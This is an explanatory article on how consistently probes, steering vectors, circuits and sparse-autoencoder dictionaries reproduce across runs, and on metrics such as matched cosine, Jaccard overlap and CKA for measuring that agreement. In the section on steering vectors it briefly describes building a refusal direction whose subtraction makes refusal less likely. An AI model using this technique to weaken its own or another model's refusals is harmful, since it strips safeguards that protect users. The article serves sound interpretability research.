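# Run-to-run agreement of probes, dictionaries, circuits and steering vectors as a noise floor for interpretability

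## What varies when an interpretability method is run again

Interpretability is the study of what information a trained neural network's internal numbers carry and which of its parts produce a given output. Most interpretability methods learn or estimate something from the network, starting from random numbers, a limited sample of texts, or both. A second run on the same network can therefore return a different result. Researchers usually report such results as facts about the network, but a result that changes between runs may partly reflect the random numbers or texts used in that run.

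Here, an artifact is anything an interpretability method learns or estimates from a model, and a run is one complete execution of the method. The artifacts covered are probes, steering vectors, circuits and dictionaries.

### The four artifacts

The models studied are mostly language models, which predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). For every token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers called an activation. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, the list has 768 entries, so an activation is a vector $h$ in a space of 768 dimensions. A direction is another vector in the same space, and the dot product of the two measures how far the activation points that way. Much of the field assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, treats this as a useful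 approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained probes to predict whether a sentence from a film review was favourable. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and turns the total into a prediction. Training sets the weights from labelled examples, and together they form a direction. If a probe predicts accurately, the information is present in the activation, but the model may not use it.

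A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The best-known example concerns refusal. One collects prompts that the model refuses and similar prompts that it answers, averages the activations over each group, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{refuse}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{comply}]$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model generates text makes refusal more likely, and subtracting it makes refusal less likely. Computing $v$ requires estimating only two averages, with no training or random initialization, so a different result has to come from different prompts or a different choice of layer and token position.

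A circuit is a subset of the connections, or edges, between a model's components that is said to carry out some behaviour. The standard test case is indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "Anna and Tom left the office, and Tom handed the keys to" with "Anna". Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, and a circuit for this task might keep 200 of them. To choose them, a discovery method scores each edge by how much the output changes when the edge's value is replaced with its value on an altered prompt. Exact scoring is slow, so most methods approximate it. They average the scores over many prompts and keep the edges with the largest effects. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that this makes a circuit a statistical estimate, because the researcher wants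 each edge's average effect over all prompts of the relevant kind but has only a sample of them.

### Dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units of analysis. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. For example, one feature in Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) responds to adverbs of frequency such as "often" and "sometimes".

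Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the network in two lines:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

The first line is the encoder. It turns the activation $h$ into a list $z$ with one number per feature, which gives the strength of that feature in this activation. The function $\sigma$ is the sparsity rule, and it leaves most of the list at zero. The second line is the decoder. Every column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results, and the sum $\hat{h}$ should come close to the original $h$. Training adjusts all the weights to lower the loss

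$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \alpha L_{reg}(z),$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second, if present, is a penalty that favours sparse lists.

Two versions of the sparsity rule matter most here. In the older one, ReLU with an L1 penalty, $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero and the penalty is the sum of the strengths in $z$. A larger $\alpha$ pushes more features to zero, but it also shrinks the features that stay active. The TopK rule keeps the $k$ largest numbers, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. Gerasimov and colleagues mostly use $k = 64$ with a dictionary of 16,384 features, so each activation becomes a sum of at most 64 directions. In both versions, researchers usually fix the length of every decoder column at one. Otherwise, training could halve the L1 penalty without changing the output by halving every strength and doubling every column.

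Training a dictionary starts from random weights and reduces a loss that does not specify which features to find. The loss has many separate minima, and Paulo and Belrose attribute to this the different dictionaries that different starting weights produce.

Two dictionaries can also look different when only the order of their features differs. If features 5 and 900 of a trained SAE are swapped, along with their encoder rows, encoder biases and decoder columns, the SAE still gives the same output for every activation, because the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter. This is called a permutation symmetry. Comparing features by number would find disagreement wherever the order had changed, and a complete shuffle would make two identical dictionaries look almost unrelated. A fair comparison therefore has to ignore the numbering and pair features by similarity, usually that of their decoder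 directions.

The other three artifacts don't have this problem as long as the model stays the same. An edge from one attention head to another has the same name in both runs, and two probes or two steering vectors share the model's coordinates. Retraining the model from scratch brings the problem back, because the neurons inside its layers can also change places.

### Seven sources of variation

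Initial weights are the source of variation most people think of when they mention a random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Paulo and Belrose vary only the initial weights and train all their SAEs on the same data in the same order. Gerasimov and colleagues do the same, using one sampling order for all their runs.

The data sample and its order can also change between runs. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), the seed sets both the initial weights of the SAEs and the texts used to train and evaluate them. In circuit discovery, often only the choice of prompts is random. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from their original one by sampling with replacement (bootstrapping) and repeated circuit discovery on each.

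Two competent analysts may choose different settings, so results can vary even though the settings are not random. Méloux and colleagues use "variance" for what happens when the data changes, and "robustness" for what happens when the analyst changes the method, for instance by taking the median of the scores instead of the mean. Mahale crossed six such choices with five seeds that selected the prompts. The choice of evaluation metric had by far the largest effect on the conclusions and the seed had almost none, so varying only the seed would have made the method look stable.

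Scoring adds variation even when the artifact stays fixed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) ran each evaluation in a common benchmark suite five times on one published SAE and found that some scores barely changed while others changed a great deal.

Numerical precision is a less obvious source of variation. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long addition depends slightly on the order of the terms. A graphics processor may add the terms in a different order when it processes sixteen texts at once than when it processes four. Khatri trained each probe once and then applied it to activations computed with other batch sizes and number formats. On prompts, only 0.076% of the probes' classifications changed. But while the model was generating text, rounding sometimes changed which token it chose, and the two runs then continued with different texts. In those cases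 12.9% of classifications changed. Nearly all of the disagreement came from changes in the probes' input rather than from the probes themselves.

The last source of variation is the training of the studied model. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) repeats one model's later training several times to compare the effect of a training stage with the effect of simply repeating it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) also retrains a model, but measures its behaviour rather than its internals.

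So the word "seed" covers quite different experiments:

| Work | What a new seed changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | The SAE's initial weights | Model, data, data order |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | The SAE's initial weights | Model, data, sampling order |
| *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* | The SAE's initial weights and the texts sampled | Model |
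| Mahale | The prompts sampled | Model, task |
| *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* | Random choices in the scoring | Model, SAE |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Initial weights of the fine-tuning and the data order | Starting model, training texts, settings, test |

An agreement figure leaves out variation from every source that the experimenters held fixed, so figures from different rows can't be compared directly. For example, Khatri trained all the probes a second time on the same stored activations and obtained exactly the same accuracy in all 7,776 evaluations. Both rounds used the same seed, and Khatri notes that the check does not show what would happen with a different one. The exact match is therefore not evidence that probes are more reproducible than SAE dictionaries. Agreement should fall as more sources vary, but the size of the drop has to be measured in each case.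 Agreement between dictionaries that started from the same weights needs particular care, since the shared start may have produced it.

### The noise floor

Suppose a carpenter measures one plank at 200.1 cm and another at 200.4 cm. If a second measurement of the first plank gives 200.5 cm, the carpenter can't conclude that the planks differ in length, because repeated measurements of the same plank differ by at least that much. The noise floor is the difference between runs that should agree. An effect must exceed it before we can attribute the effect to something else.

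Kirouane and Petrocheilos use the same comparison. They were fine-tuning language models (training existing models further on a smaller set of texts) to reason in Greek. For several weeks they compared training recipes by test accuracy, found little improvement, blamed their training texts and built five more collections. Eventually they retrained one recipe, changing only the seed. Three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than every difference they had been interpreting, so five conclusions they had already written down no longer held. They call the repeated run the control condition because it gives the spread of results from "doing nothing at all", and every claimed improvement has to stand out against that spread.

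The error bar that papers normally report does not show how much a model's score would change with another training run. It covers only sampling error, which is about 3.4 points on a test of 1,000 questions and reflects how much the score would change with different questions.

Three runs give only a rough floor. The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.4 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7. Two of the scores are also nearly identical while the third is far lower, so the seed may cause an occasional failure rather than an even scatter. If 4.4 is about right, the number of runs $n$ that each recipe needs in order to reveal a true difference $\Delta$ is roughly

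$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2,$$

with $\sigma = 4.4$. The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. A difference of 6.3 points needs about 11 runs per recipe, and one of 3.2 points about 40. Kirouane and Petrocheilos could afford neither.

Different measurements of the same runs can have very different noise floors. Across the same three seeds, the typical length of the model's reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words, down from 1,010 before fine-tuning. That drop of more than 850 words is hard to attribute to the seed, since the three seeds differ by at most 20 words. But the share of answers that lacked the requested final line was 10%, 41% and 3%, which is even less steady than accuracy.

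### Agreement, chance and effects

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether two runs agree, whether they agree more than they would by chance, and whether an effect of interest is larger than their disagreement.

Across Mahale's circuit analyses, which differ in settings and prompts, the median pair of circuits shares only 4% of its combined edges. Two random circuits of 200 edges, the typical size, would share about 0.3%. The discovered circuits agree much more than chance, though Mahale warns that with so many possible edges, beating chance "is not evidence of much".

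Neither figure answers the question about effects. Suppose a researcher finds one circuit before fine-tuning and another after, and the two share 10% of their edges. If two circuits found in the unchanged model also share about 10%, the low overlap is no evidence that fine-tuning had any effect.

Dismissing an effect because it is smaller than the gap between two single runs can also be a mistake, since enough runs on each side can show that the effect is real. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a loss of 6.9 points of accuracy, which they trace to the half of their training texts that gives answers without written-out reasoning. The loss is within their 7.7-point range, but it is based on 15 separately trained models, and randomly relabelling those models would produce a difference that large less than one time in a thousand.

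## How two runs are compared: matched cosine, Jaccard overlap and CKA

The easiest artifacts to compare are two probes or two steering vectors from the same model, since each is one direction in a shared space. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine ignores length. That can matter for a steering vector, because a vector twice as long moves the activation twice as far. Dictionaries, circuits and whole sets of activations need other scores.

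### Pairing the features of two dictionaries

Suppose two runs each produce a dictionary of three features. The matrix below holds the cosines between their decoder directions, with a row for each feature of the first dictionary and a column for each feature of the second:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0.85 & 0.3 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The mean maximum cosine averages the largest number in each row, which gives (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.6)/3 = 0.78. It is simple to compute, but rows 1 and 2 both have their maximum in column 1, so one feature of the second dictionary counts twice and another not at all. The score also depends on which dictionary comes first, since averaging the column maxima instead gives (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6)/3 = 0.77.

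Hungarian matching gives each feature exactly one partner and finds the pairing with the highest total. Pairing row 1 with its nearest neighbour leaves row 2 with 0.3 at best, for a total of 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.8. Pairing row 1 with column 2 and row 2 with column 1 gives 0.8 + 0.85 + 0.6 = 2.25. This is the highest total of the six possible pairings, with an average of 0.75 per pair.

Paulo and Belrose consider one-to-one matching more principled than nearest-neighbour matching, but the choice made little difference in their SAEs because the one-to-one algorithm paired most features with their nearest neighbours. Two features can also legitimately share a nearest neighbour, as when one run learns a single feature and another learns two more specific versions of it. One-to-one matching then has to pair one of the specific features with a poor match.

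Researchers often want to count the features that both runs found instead of averaging the similarities. They treat a matched pair as shared if its similarity reaches a cut-off, usually 0.7, and report the "fraction shared". In the example the matched pairs score 0.8, 0.85 and 0.6, so two of the three pass and the fraction shared is 67%. Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. They compute one matching from the decoder directions and a second from the encoder rows, and they count a feature as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines reach 0.7. The encoder matters because two features can add the same direction to the reconstruction and still respond to different texts.

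Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed reporting the average of the matched similarities, under the name pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries of $F$ features each,

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{F}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{F} \frac{|a_i \cdot b_{\pi(i)}|}{\|a_i\|\,\|b_{\pi(i)}\|},$$

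where $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one pairings. With more than two runs, they average the score over all pairs of runs. It equals 1 when one dictionary is a reordered copy of the other, even if some features have a different length or the opposite sign. The tolerance for sign is generous. In a ReLU autoencoder the strengths are never negative, so a feature that points the opposite way can't do the same job.

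In the example, PW-MCC is 0.75 and the fraction shared is 67%, but the two numbers can be much further apart. If every matched pair had a cosine of 0.69, PW-MCC would be 0.69 and the fraction shared would be zero. If half the pairs were exact copies and the other half had a cosine of 0.38, PW-MCC would again be 0.69, but the fraction shared would be 50%. An average of 0.69 therefore doesn't show whether the runs found slightly different versions of everything or the same version of half. A histogram of the matched cosines would. Paulo and Belrose's histogram has two humps, one of close matches and one of poor ones, so a cut-off between them describes the data well.

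All of these scores give a feature that fires on one token in a million the same weight as one that fires on every page. PW-MCC also ignores the encoder. It is slow to compute for large dictionaries because the work grows with the cube of the number of features. Song and colleagues needed a few hours on a multi-core processor for 65,536 features.

Song and colleagues tested PW-MCC on artificial data generated from a known dictionary, so they could also score each SAE against the true features. When the SAE had as many features as the true dictionary, agreement between runs and recovery of the true features rose and levelled off together. When it had 160 features for 80 true ones, recovery was 0.95 but agreement between runs was only 0.77. With spare capacity, several learned features can match the same true feature about equally well, and different runs learn different ones. Two good dictionaries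 can therefore have a low PW-MCC. They also warn that consistent dictionaries can still support explanations that are plausible but wrong about the model.

### The best match among random directions

A feature's best match in another dictionary will have a positive cosine even if both dictionaries are random, because it is the best of thousands. To estimate how large, take two random directions in $d$ dimensions. Their cosine averages 0 and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. For large $d$ it is close to normally distributed, so the chance that it exceeds $t$ is roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$. Among $F$ random candidates, about $F e^{-dt^2/2}$ exceed $t$. The best match lies near the value of $t$ at which this number drops to one:

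$$F e^{-dt^2/2} = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{d}}$$

For $F$ = 16,384 and $d$ = 768, this gives 0.16. The approximation is slightly too high, and a more accurate one gives 0.14. One-to-one matching lowers the average a little further, because some features' best matches are already paired with other features.

Chance therefore can't explain a cosine of 0.7 in 768 dimensions. The cut-off is meant to separate features that mean the same thing from features that are merely related. One matched pair in Paulo and Belrose's results has a cosine of 0.44, far above chance, but automated descriptions identify the first feature as abbreviated place and institution names in legal citations and the second as punctuation marks. Another pair has a cosine of 0.75, and both descriptions concern percent signs.

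Chance agreement becomes a serious problem in fewer dimensions. Song and colleagues ran one of their artificial tests with 16 true features in 8 dimensions. In that space, the nearest of 16 random directions has an average absolute cosine of about 0.68 with a given feature, and one-to-one matching lowers this only to roughly 0.6. The TopK autoencoder scored 0.97 against the true dictionary, clearly above chance, but the standard autoencoder's 0.63 is about what random directions would score.

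The same problem can arise in a large model if its features lie mostly in a low-dimensional subspace. In 50 dimensions, 16,384 random directions would produce a best-match cosine of about 0.5. The formula also assumes that directions are spread evenly around the origin. Its estimate is far too low if all features share a common component, as they do in the archetypal autoencoders discussed later.

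### Overlap between circuits

Edges have names, so comparing two circuits only requires counting. The Jaccard index divides the number of edges in both circuits by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two circuits of 200 edges that share 100 of them contain 300 different edges, so $J$ = 100/300 = 0.33, even though they have half their edges in common. Two circuits of equal size that share a fraction $s$ of their edges have a Jaccard index of $s/(2-s)$. The median Jaccard index of 4% in Mahale's circuit analyses would correspond to sharing about 8% of each circuit's edges if the circuits were equal in size.

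The Jaccard index is harder to interpret when the circuits differ in size. If a circuit of 50 edges lies entirely inside one of 200, the index is 50/200 = 0.25, which is lower than for the two circuits that share only half their edges. Containment, the share of the smaller circuit's edges that are also in the larger, is 1 for the nested pair and 0.5 for the other. It can't replace the Jaccard index, because a "circuit" made of every edge in the model would have a containment of 1 with any other circuit.

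In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) trains a small set of added weights so that a behaviour needs fewer edges, and compares the circuits from three seeds. On indirect object identification, the median Jaccard index between seeds was 0.53 and the median containment was 0.93, so much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. In one model, Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for this task had between 8 and 267 edges. Even if the smallest lay wholly inside the largest, their Jaccard index would be only 8/267, or about 0.03.

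The chance level follows from the sizes. Suppose both runs pick $k$ edges at random from $N$. Each edge of the first circuit has a probability of $k/N$ of being in the second, so they share $k^2/N$ edges on average, and together they contain $2k - k^2/N$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{k^2/N}{2k - k^2/N} = \frac{k}{2N-k}.$$

The chance level for Jaccard overlap is approximate because the average of a ratio differs slightly from the ratio of the averages. With $k$ = 200 and Mahale's $N$ = 32,491, two random circuits share 1.2 edges on average, which gives the chance level of 0.003 mentioned earlier. For containment, the chance level is the size of the larger circuit divided by $N$, here 0.006.

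The result depends heavily on how the researcher divides the model into edges. Senthil Kumar's graph of the same GPT-2 small has only 2,041 edges, and there two random circuits of 200 edges would score 0.05, about 17 times as much. A ratio such as "50 times chance" is therefore hard to interpret without $N$. If a discovery method favours late layers whatever the task, its circuits for two unrelated tasks will still overlap more than random ones. A harder test would use random circuits with the same number of edges in each layer as the discovered ones.

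### Comparing activations with CKA

When a model is retrained, its neurons can change places and mix, so that one neuron in the first copy corresponds to a combination of many in the second. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA) for neural networks, which avoids this problem by comparing examples instead of neurons. CKA measures whether sentences with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other.

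Both models process the same $n$ texts. The matrix $X$ holds the activations of the first, with one row per text and one column per neuron, and $Y$ holds those of the second. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every neuron of one model and every neuron of the other. The same number results from comparing the tables $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, which list the dot product of every text with every other text. CKA is the cosine between these two tables and runs from 0 to 1.

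CKA stays the same if all of one model's activations are rotated, because rotation preserves the dot products between texts, or if they are all multiplied by the same number. Kornblith and colleagues deliberately let CKA change when activations are stretched along particular directions, unlike some older scores. They proved that any score that ignores such stretching gives the same result for every layer with at least as many neurons as examples (provided the activations are not degenerate). They also argued that the stretching carries information, since the activations of networks trained from different starting weights tend to vary most along similar directions.

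A small example shows how far CKA and matched cosine can differ. Suppose one model's activations on four texts are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a second model's are the same vectors rotated by 45 degrees. Then $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$ both have 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so each has a norm of $\sqrt{8}$. The four entries of $Y^\top X$ are $\pm\sqrt{2}$ and their squares add up to 8, so CKA is 8/8 = 1.

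Suppose one dictionary contains the two original axes as features and another contains the two rotated ones. Every axis is 45 degrees from its partner, so each matched cosine is 0.71. This is just above the usual cut-off of 0.7, so the fraction shared is 100%, even though each rotated feature is an equal mixture of the two original ones. If a rotation instead mixes four axes in equal parts, every cosine is 0.5 and the fraction shared drops to zero, while CKA is still 1.

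Real networks show the same pattern. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, trained the image classifier ResNet-18 three times on each of two standard collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, changing only the seed. They took the 512 numbers that the network computes just before its output layer and correlated each number across images with the same-numbered one from another seed. The average correlation was almost exactly zero. They then used half the test images to find the rotation or reflection that best maps one network's activations onto the other's (orthogonal Procrustes alignment), applied it to the other half and measured the correlation again:

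| Agreement between seeds | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Same-numbered dimensions, before alignment | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Same-numbered dimensions, after alignment | 0.813 | 0.902 |
| Linear CKA | 0.852 | 0.924 |

Testing on separate images matters because a rotation in 512 dimensions has enough free parameters to fit noise. The first row is near zero because the output layer can undo almost any rotation of its input, so training barely favors one set of coordinates over another. The same reasoning applies when a probe or steering vector is carried over from one training run of a language model to another, so a low cosine between the two runs' directions may only reflect the change of coordinates.

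High CKA does not support a claim about individual neurons. In *Geometric Stability*, Raju (2026) split activation coordinates into random halves and measured how well the distances between examples computed from one half predicted those computed from the other. Rotating one set of activations reduced this score from 0.903 to nearly zero, but CKA between the original and rotated versions was 1.000.

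### Criticism of CKA, and the replies

The most detailed attack on CKA comes from Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. They proved that moving a single example can destroy the score. Take a set of activations and a copy of it, and move one example $\hat{x}$ in the copy further and further away. CKA between the two sets then approaches

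$$\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\|\hat{x}\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}, \qquad D = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Here the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the original activations along their principal directions, and $D$ is the activations' effective dimension, which is large when the variance is spread over many directions. The limit is 0.0007 for 10,000 examples with an effective dimension of 50 and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the centre, even though the other 9,999 examples are identical in the two sets.

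Outliers can also raise CKA. Davari and colleagues recount that a few dominant data points caused the high CKA between the late layers of large image networks.

Their experiments show that CKA can rise or fall substantially while a network's behaviour barely changes. They shifted one class of images in a trained network's activations without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA with the unshifted version fell towards zero, yet a single linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy. They also retrained a network to maximise CKA between all its layers, and then to minimise it. Accuracy was 85.9% before retraining, 85.5% with CKA maximised and 85.4% with it minimised.

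The early layers of a network trained on CIFAR-10 had high CKA with those of an untrained network, although their filters looked nothing alike. All the networks received the same images, and early layers probably preserve much of the similarity among those images. For such layers, CKA with an untrained network is a more demanding baseline than zero.

Duplication alone can also lower CKA. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists redundant features and unequal scaling among the factors that reduce CKA between otherwise equivalent networks. If one neuron in a layer of 100 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance is replaced with 1,000 copies of itself, the layer carries the same information, but its CKA with the original is 0.11.

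CKA's defenders have mostly responded to criticism by explaining what it measures. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show that linear CKA is the average agreement between two networks' linear readouts. They assign each example a target number, fit a linear readout of the targets to each network's activations with a penalty on large weights, and take the dot product of the two sets of predictions. This dot product equals linear CKA when averaged over random targets and scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

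Their derivation also explains the sensitivity to outliers. The penalty on the weights makes the readout rely most on directions in which the activations vary a lot, and one distant example is enough to create such a direction. The average also covers all possible targets equally, and most of these are unrelated to the model's task. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) adds that CKA and related scores were never meant to show that two systems use the same mechanism.

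Whether CKA tracks differences in model behaviour in practice is an open question. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that CKA did this better than older correlation-based scores in one study and worse than newer scores in others, and that no score won consistently. Davari and colleagues write that some of their transformations may not occur in many applications. They urge most caution when nobody controls how the models were made, and they recommend using several scores together. Comparing repeated runs of one training recipe is a relatively safe use of CKA, but it is still worth checking that the result holds without the few most extreme examples.

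### CKA between unrelated activations

Two unrelated sets of activations have a CKA above zero. With few examples and many neurons, some neurons correlate by chance, and CKA adds up all the squared correlations. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that for $d$ neurons and $n$ examples, the chance level grows in proportion to $d/n$.

A fuller approximation is easy to derive for normally distributed activations. If both networks have the same total variance $T$ and the same effective dimension $D$, the squared covariances between unrelated neurons add up to about $T^2/n$. The squared covariances within one network add up to $T^2/D$, plus the same accidental $T^2/n$. The ratio is

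$$\text{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{T^2/n}{T^2/D + T^2/n} = \frac{D}{n+D}.$$

If all 768 directions vary equally, the chance level is 0.43 with 1,000 texts and 0.07 with 10,000. Real activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others. With an effective dimension of 50, the chance level is about 0.05 with only 1,000 texts.

Searching for the best-matching pair of layers raises the score further. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs to search, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. Gröger and colleagues show that the highest score that arises by chance can grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs.

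Gröger and colleagues' remedy works for any similarity score. It shuffles the rows of $Y$, so that each text in one model lines up with a random text in the other, and recomputes the score many times. The real score counts as evidence of similarity only if it exceeds nearly all of the shuffled scores. When researchers report the best of many layer pairs, they must repeat that search for each shuffle and record the best score. With this correction, Gröger and colleagues found that most of the CKA evidence that larger models grow more alike disappeared, while agreement about which examples are each other's nearest neighbours remained.

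*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) disputes part of this. It agrees that chance matters but says the chance level depends on effective dimension, not the number of neurons. Reducing every model to 128 dimensions barely changed the trend towards higher CKA in one family of language models. After subtracting the average shuffled score, the trend was still strong in the last layer but not statistically significant in the middle layers.

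Another remedy is to correct the formula. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) corrects it for the small number of examples. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) also corrects for recording only some of the neurons, which is a problem in brain recordings but not in a language model whose activations are all available.

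### Pairs that share a run

Nine runs give 36 pairs, which is how many Paulo and Belrose matched. An error bar computed as if the 36 scores were independent will be too small, because each run contributes to eight of them.

Suppose runs A and B agree at 0.8, while A and C agree at 0.5 and so do B and C. Both low scores involve C, so a single unlucky run may be responsible for both, and they are not independent evidence of poor agreement.

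The size of the effect is easy to work out if each score is an overall mean plus a contribution from each of its two runs plus independent noise:

$$s_{ij} = \mu + a_i + a_j + e_{ij}$$

Averaging over all pairs of $k$ runs gives a variance of

$$\frac{4\sigma_a^2}{k} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{k(k-1)},$$

where $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance of the run contributions and $\sigma_e^2$ that of the noise. The first term shrinks with the number of runs, not the number of pairs. If most of the variation comes from the runs, the naive error bar is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{k-1}$, or 2.8 for nine runs. A better error bar comes from leaving out one whole run at a time and seeing how much the average moves. Using each run only once would make the pairs independent, but nine runs provide just four such pairs.

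Related runs cause the same problem in other designs. Senthil Kumar had 96 runs, with three seeds for each of 32 combinations of task and model. He treated the 32 combinations as his observations and obtained a p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ for his main comparison, whereas counting all 96 runs as independent would have given about 10⁻²⁹. Li and Ni computed two difficulty scores for the same training images and found that the scores' errors had a correlation of 0.28 when both scores came from the same training run, so they compared scores from different seeds instead.

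The chance levels below use the sizes from the examples above: 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and circuits of 200 edges out of 32,491.

| Score | What it ignores | Chance level | Artifact it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Length | 0 on average, mostly within ±0.07 | Probes, steering vectors |
| Mean maximum cosine | Repeated use of one feature, firing frequency, the encoder | About 0.16 | Dictionaries, including those of unequal size |
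| PW-MCC | Order, sign and length of features, firing frequency, the encoder | Slightly below 0.16 | Dictionaries of equal size |
| Fraction shared at 0.7 | How far a pair is above or below the cut-off | Practically 0 | Dictionaries whose matched cosines form two clear groups |
| Jaccard index | Whether disagreement comes from size or from the choice of edges | $k/(2N-k)$, here 0.003 | Circuits of similar size |
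| Containment | Extra edges in the larger circuit | Larger circuit's size divided by $N$, here 0.006 | Circuits of unequal size, alongside Jaccard |
| Linear CKA | Rotation and overall scale, and so the identity of single neurons | About $D/(n+D)$ | Activations of two models on the same texts |

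## Sparse autoencoders that differ only in their seed

The most direct way to test whether an SAE finds a fixed set of features is to retrain it from different starting weights and change nothing else. Paulo and Belrose did this mainly on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They trained SAEs with 32,768 features on activations from 8 billion tokens, taken at the output of the sixth layer's MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately). Under their strict rule, which requires the encoder and decoder to agree, two SAEs shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, a model about fifty times as large, two SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30%.

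An earlier blog post about the project by the research group EleutherAI reports 53% for a pair of SAEs on Pythia-160M. The layer, dictionary size and amount of data are the same as in the later account, so the 11-point difference apparently comes from smaller details of training or the choice of pair.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. On average, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same independent 42% chance of appearing in each new run, only $0.58^8$, or about 1%, would be missing from all eight. Some features must therefore recur much more reliably than others. The unmatched share fell slowly as runs were added, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that reaches zero. Nine runs are few for such an extrapolation, but they show that pooling two or three SAEs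 would still miss many features.

Many of the unmatched features are interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature from texts that activate it, then tested whether the model could use the description to pick out other activating texts. Guessing would score 0.5, and the average was 0.72. Features found in more runs scored higher on average, but many found in only one run also scored well. One of these responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87, but its cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose chose this example because the description scored well in one run and badly in the other, so it doesn't show how common such features are.

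### What raises and lowers agreement

Larger dictionaries agreed less in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) uses the smallest dictionary in this literature, an SAE with only 15 features that sorts a reasoning model's sentences into categories. Venhoff and colleagues trained it five times with different seeds. In an average pair of runs, 93.3% of the features (14 of 15) matched a feature in the other run with a cosine above 0.7, and the mean cosine was 0.886. An SAE with so few features can describe only the largest patterns in the data, which probably leaves little room for runs to differ. Venhoff and colleagues contrast their result with the 30% on Llama, but they describe a single matching and don't require the encoder and decoder to agree. The gap might be smaller under that stricter rule.

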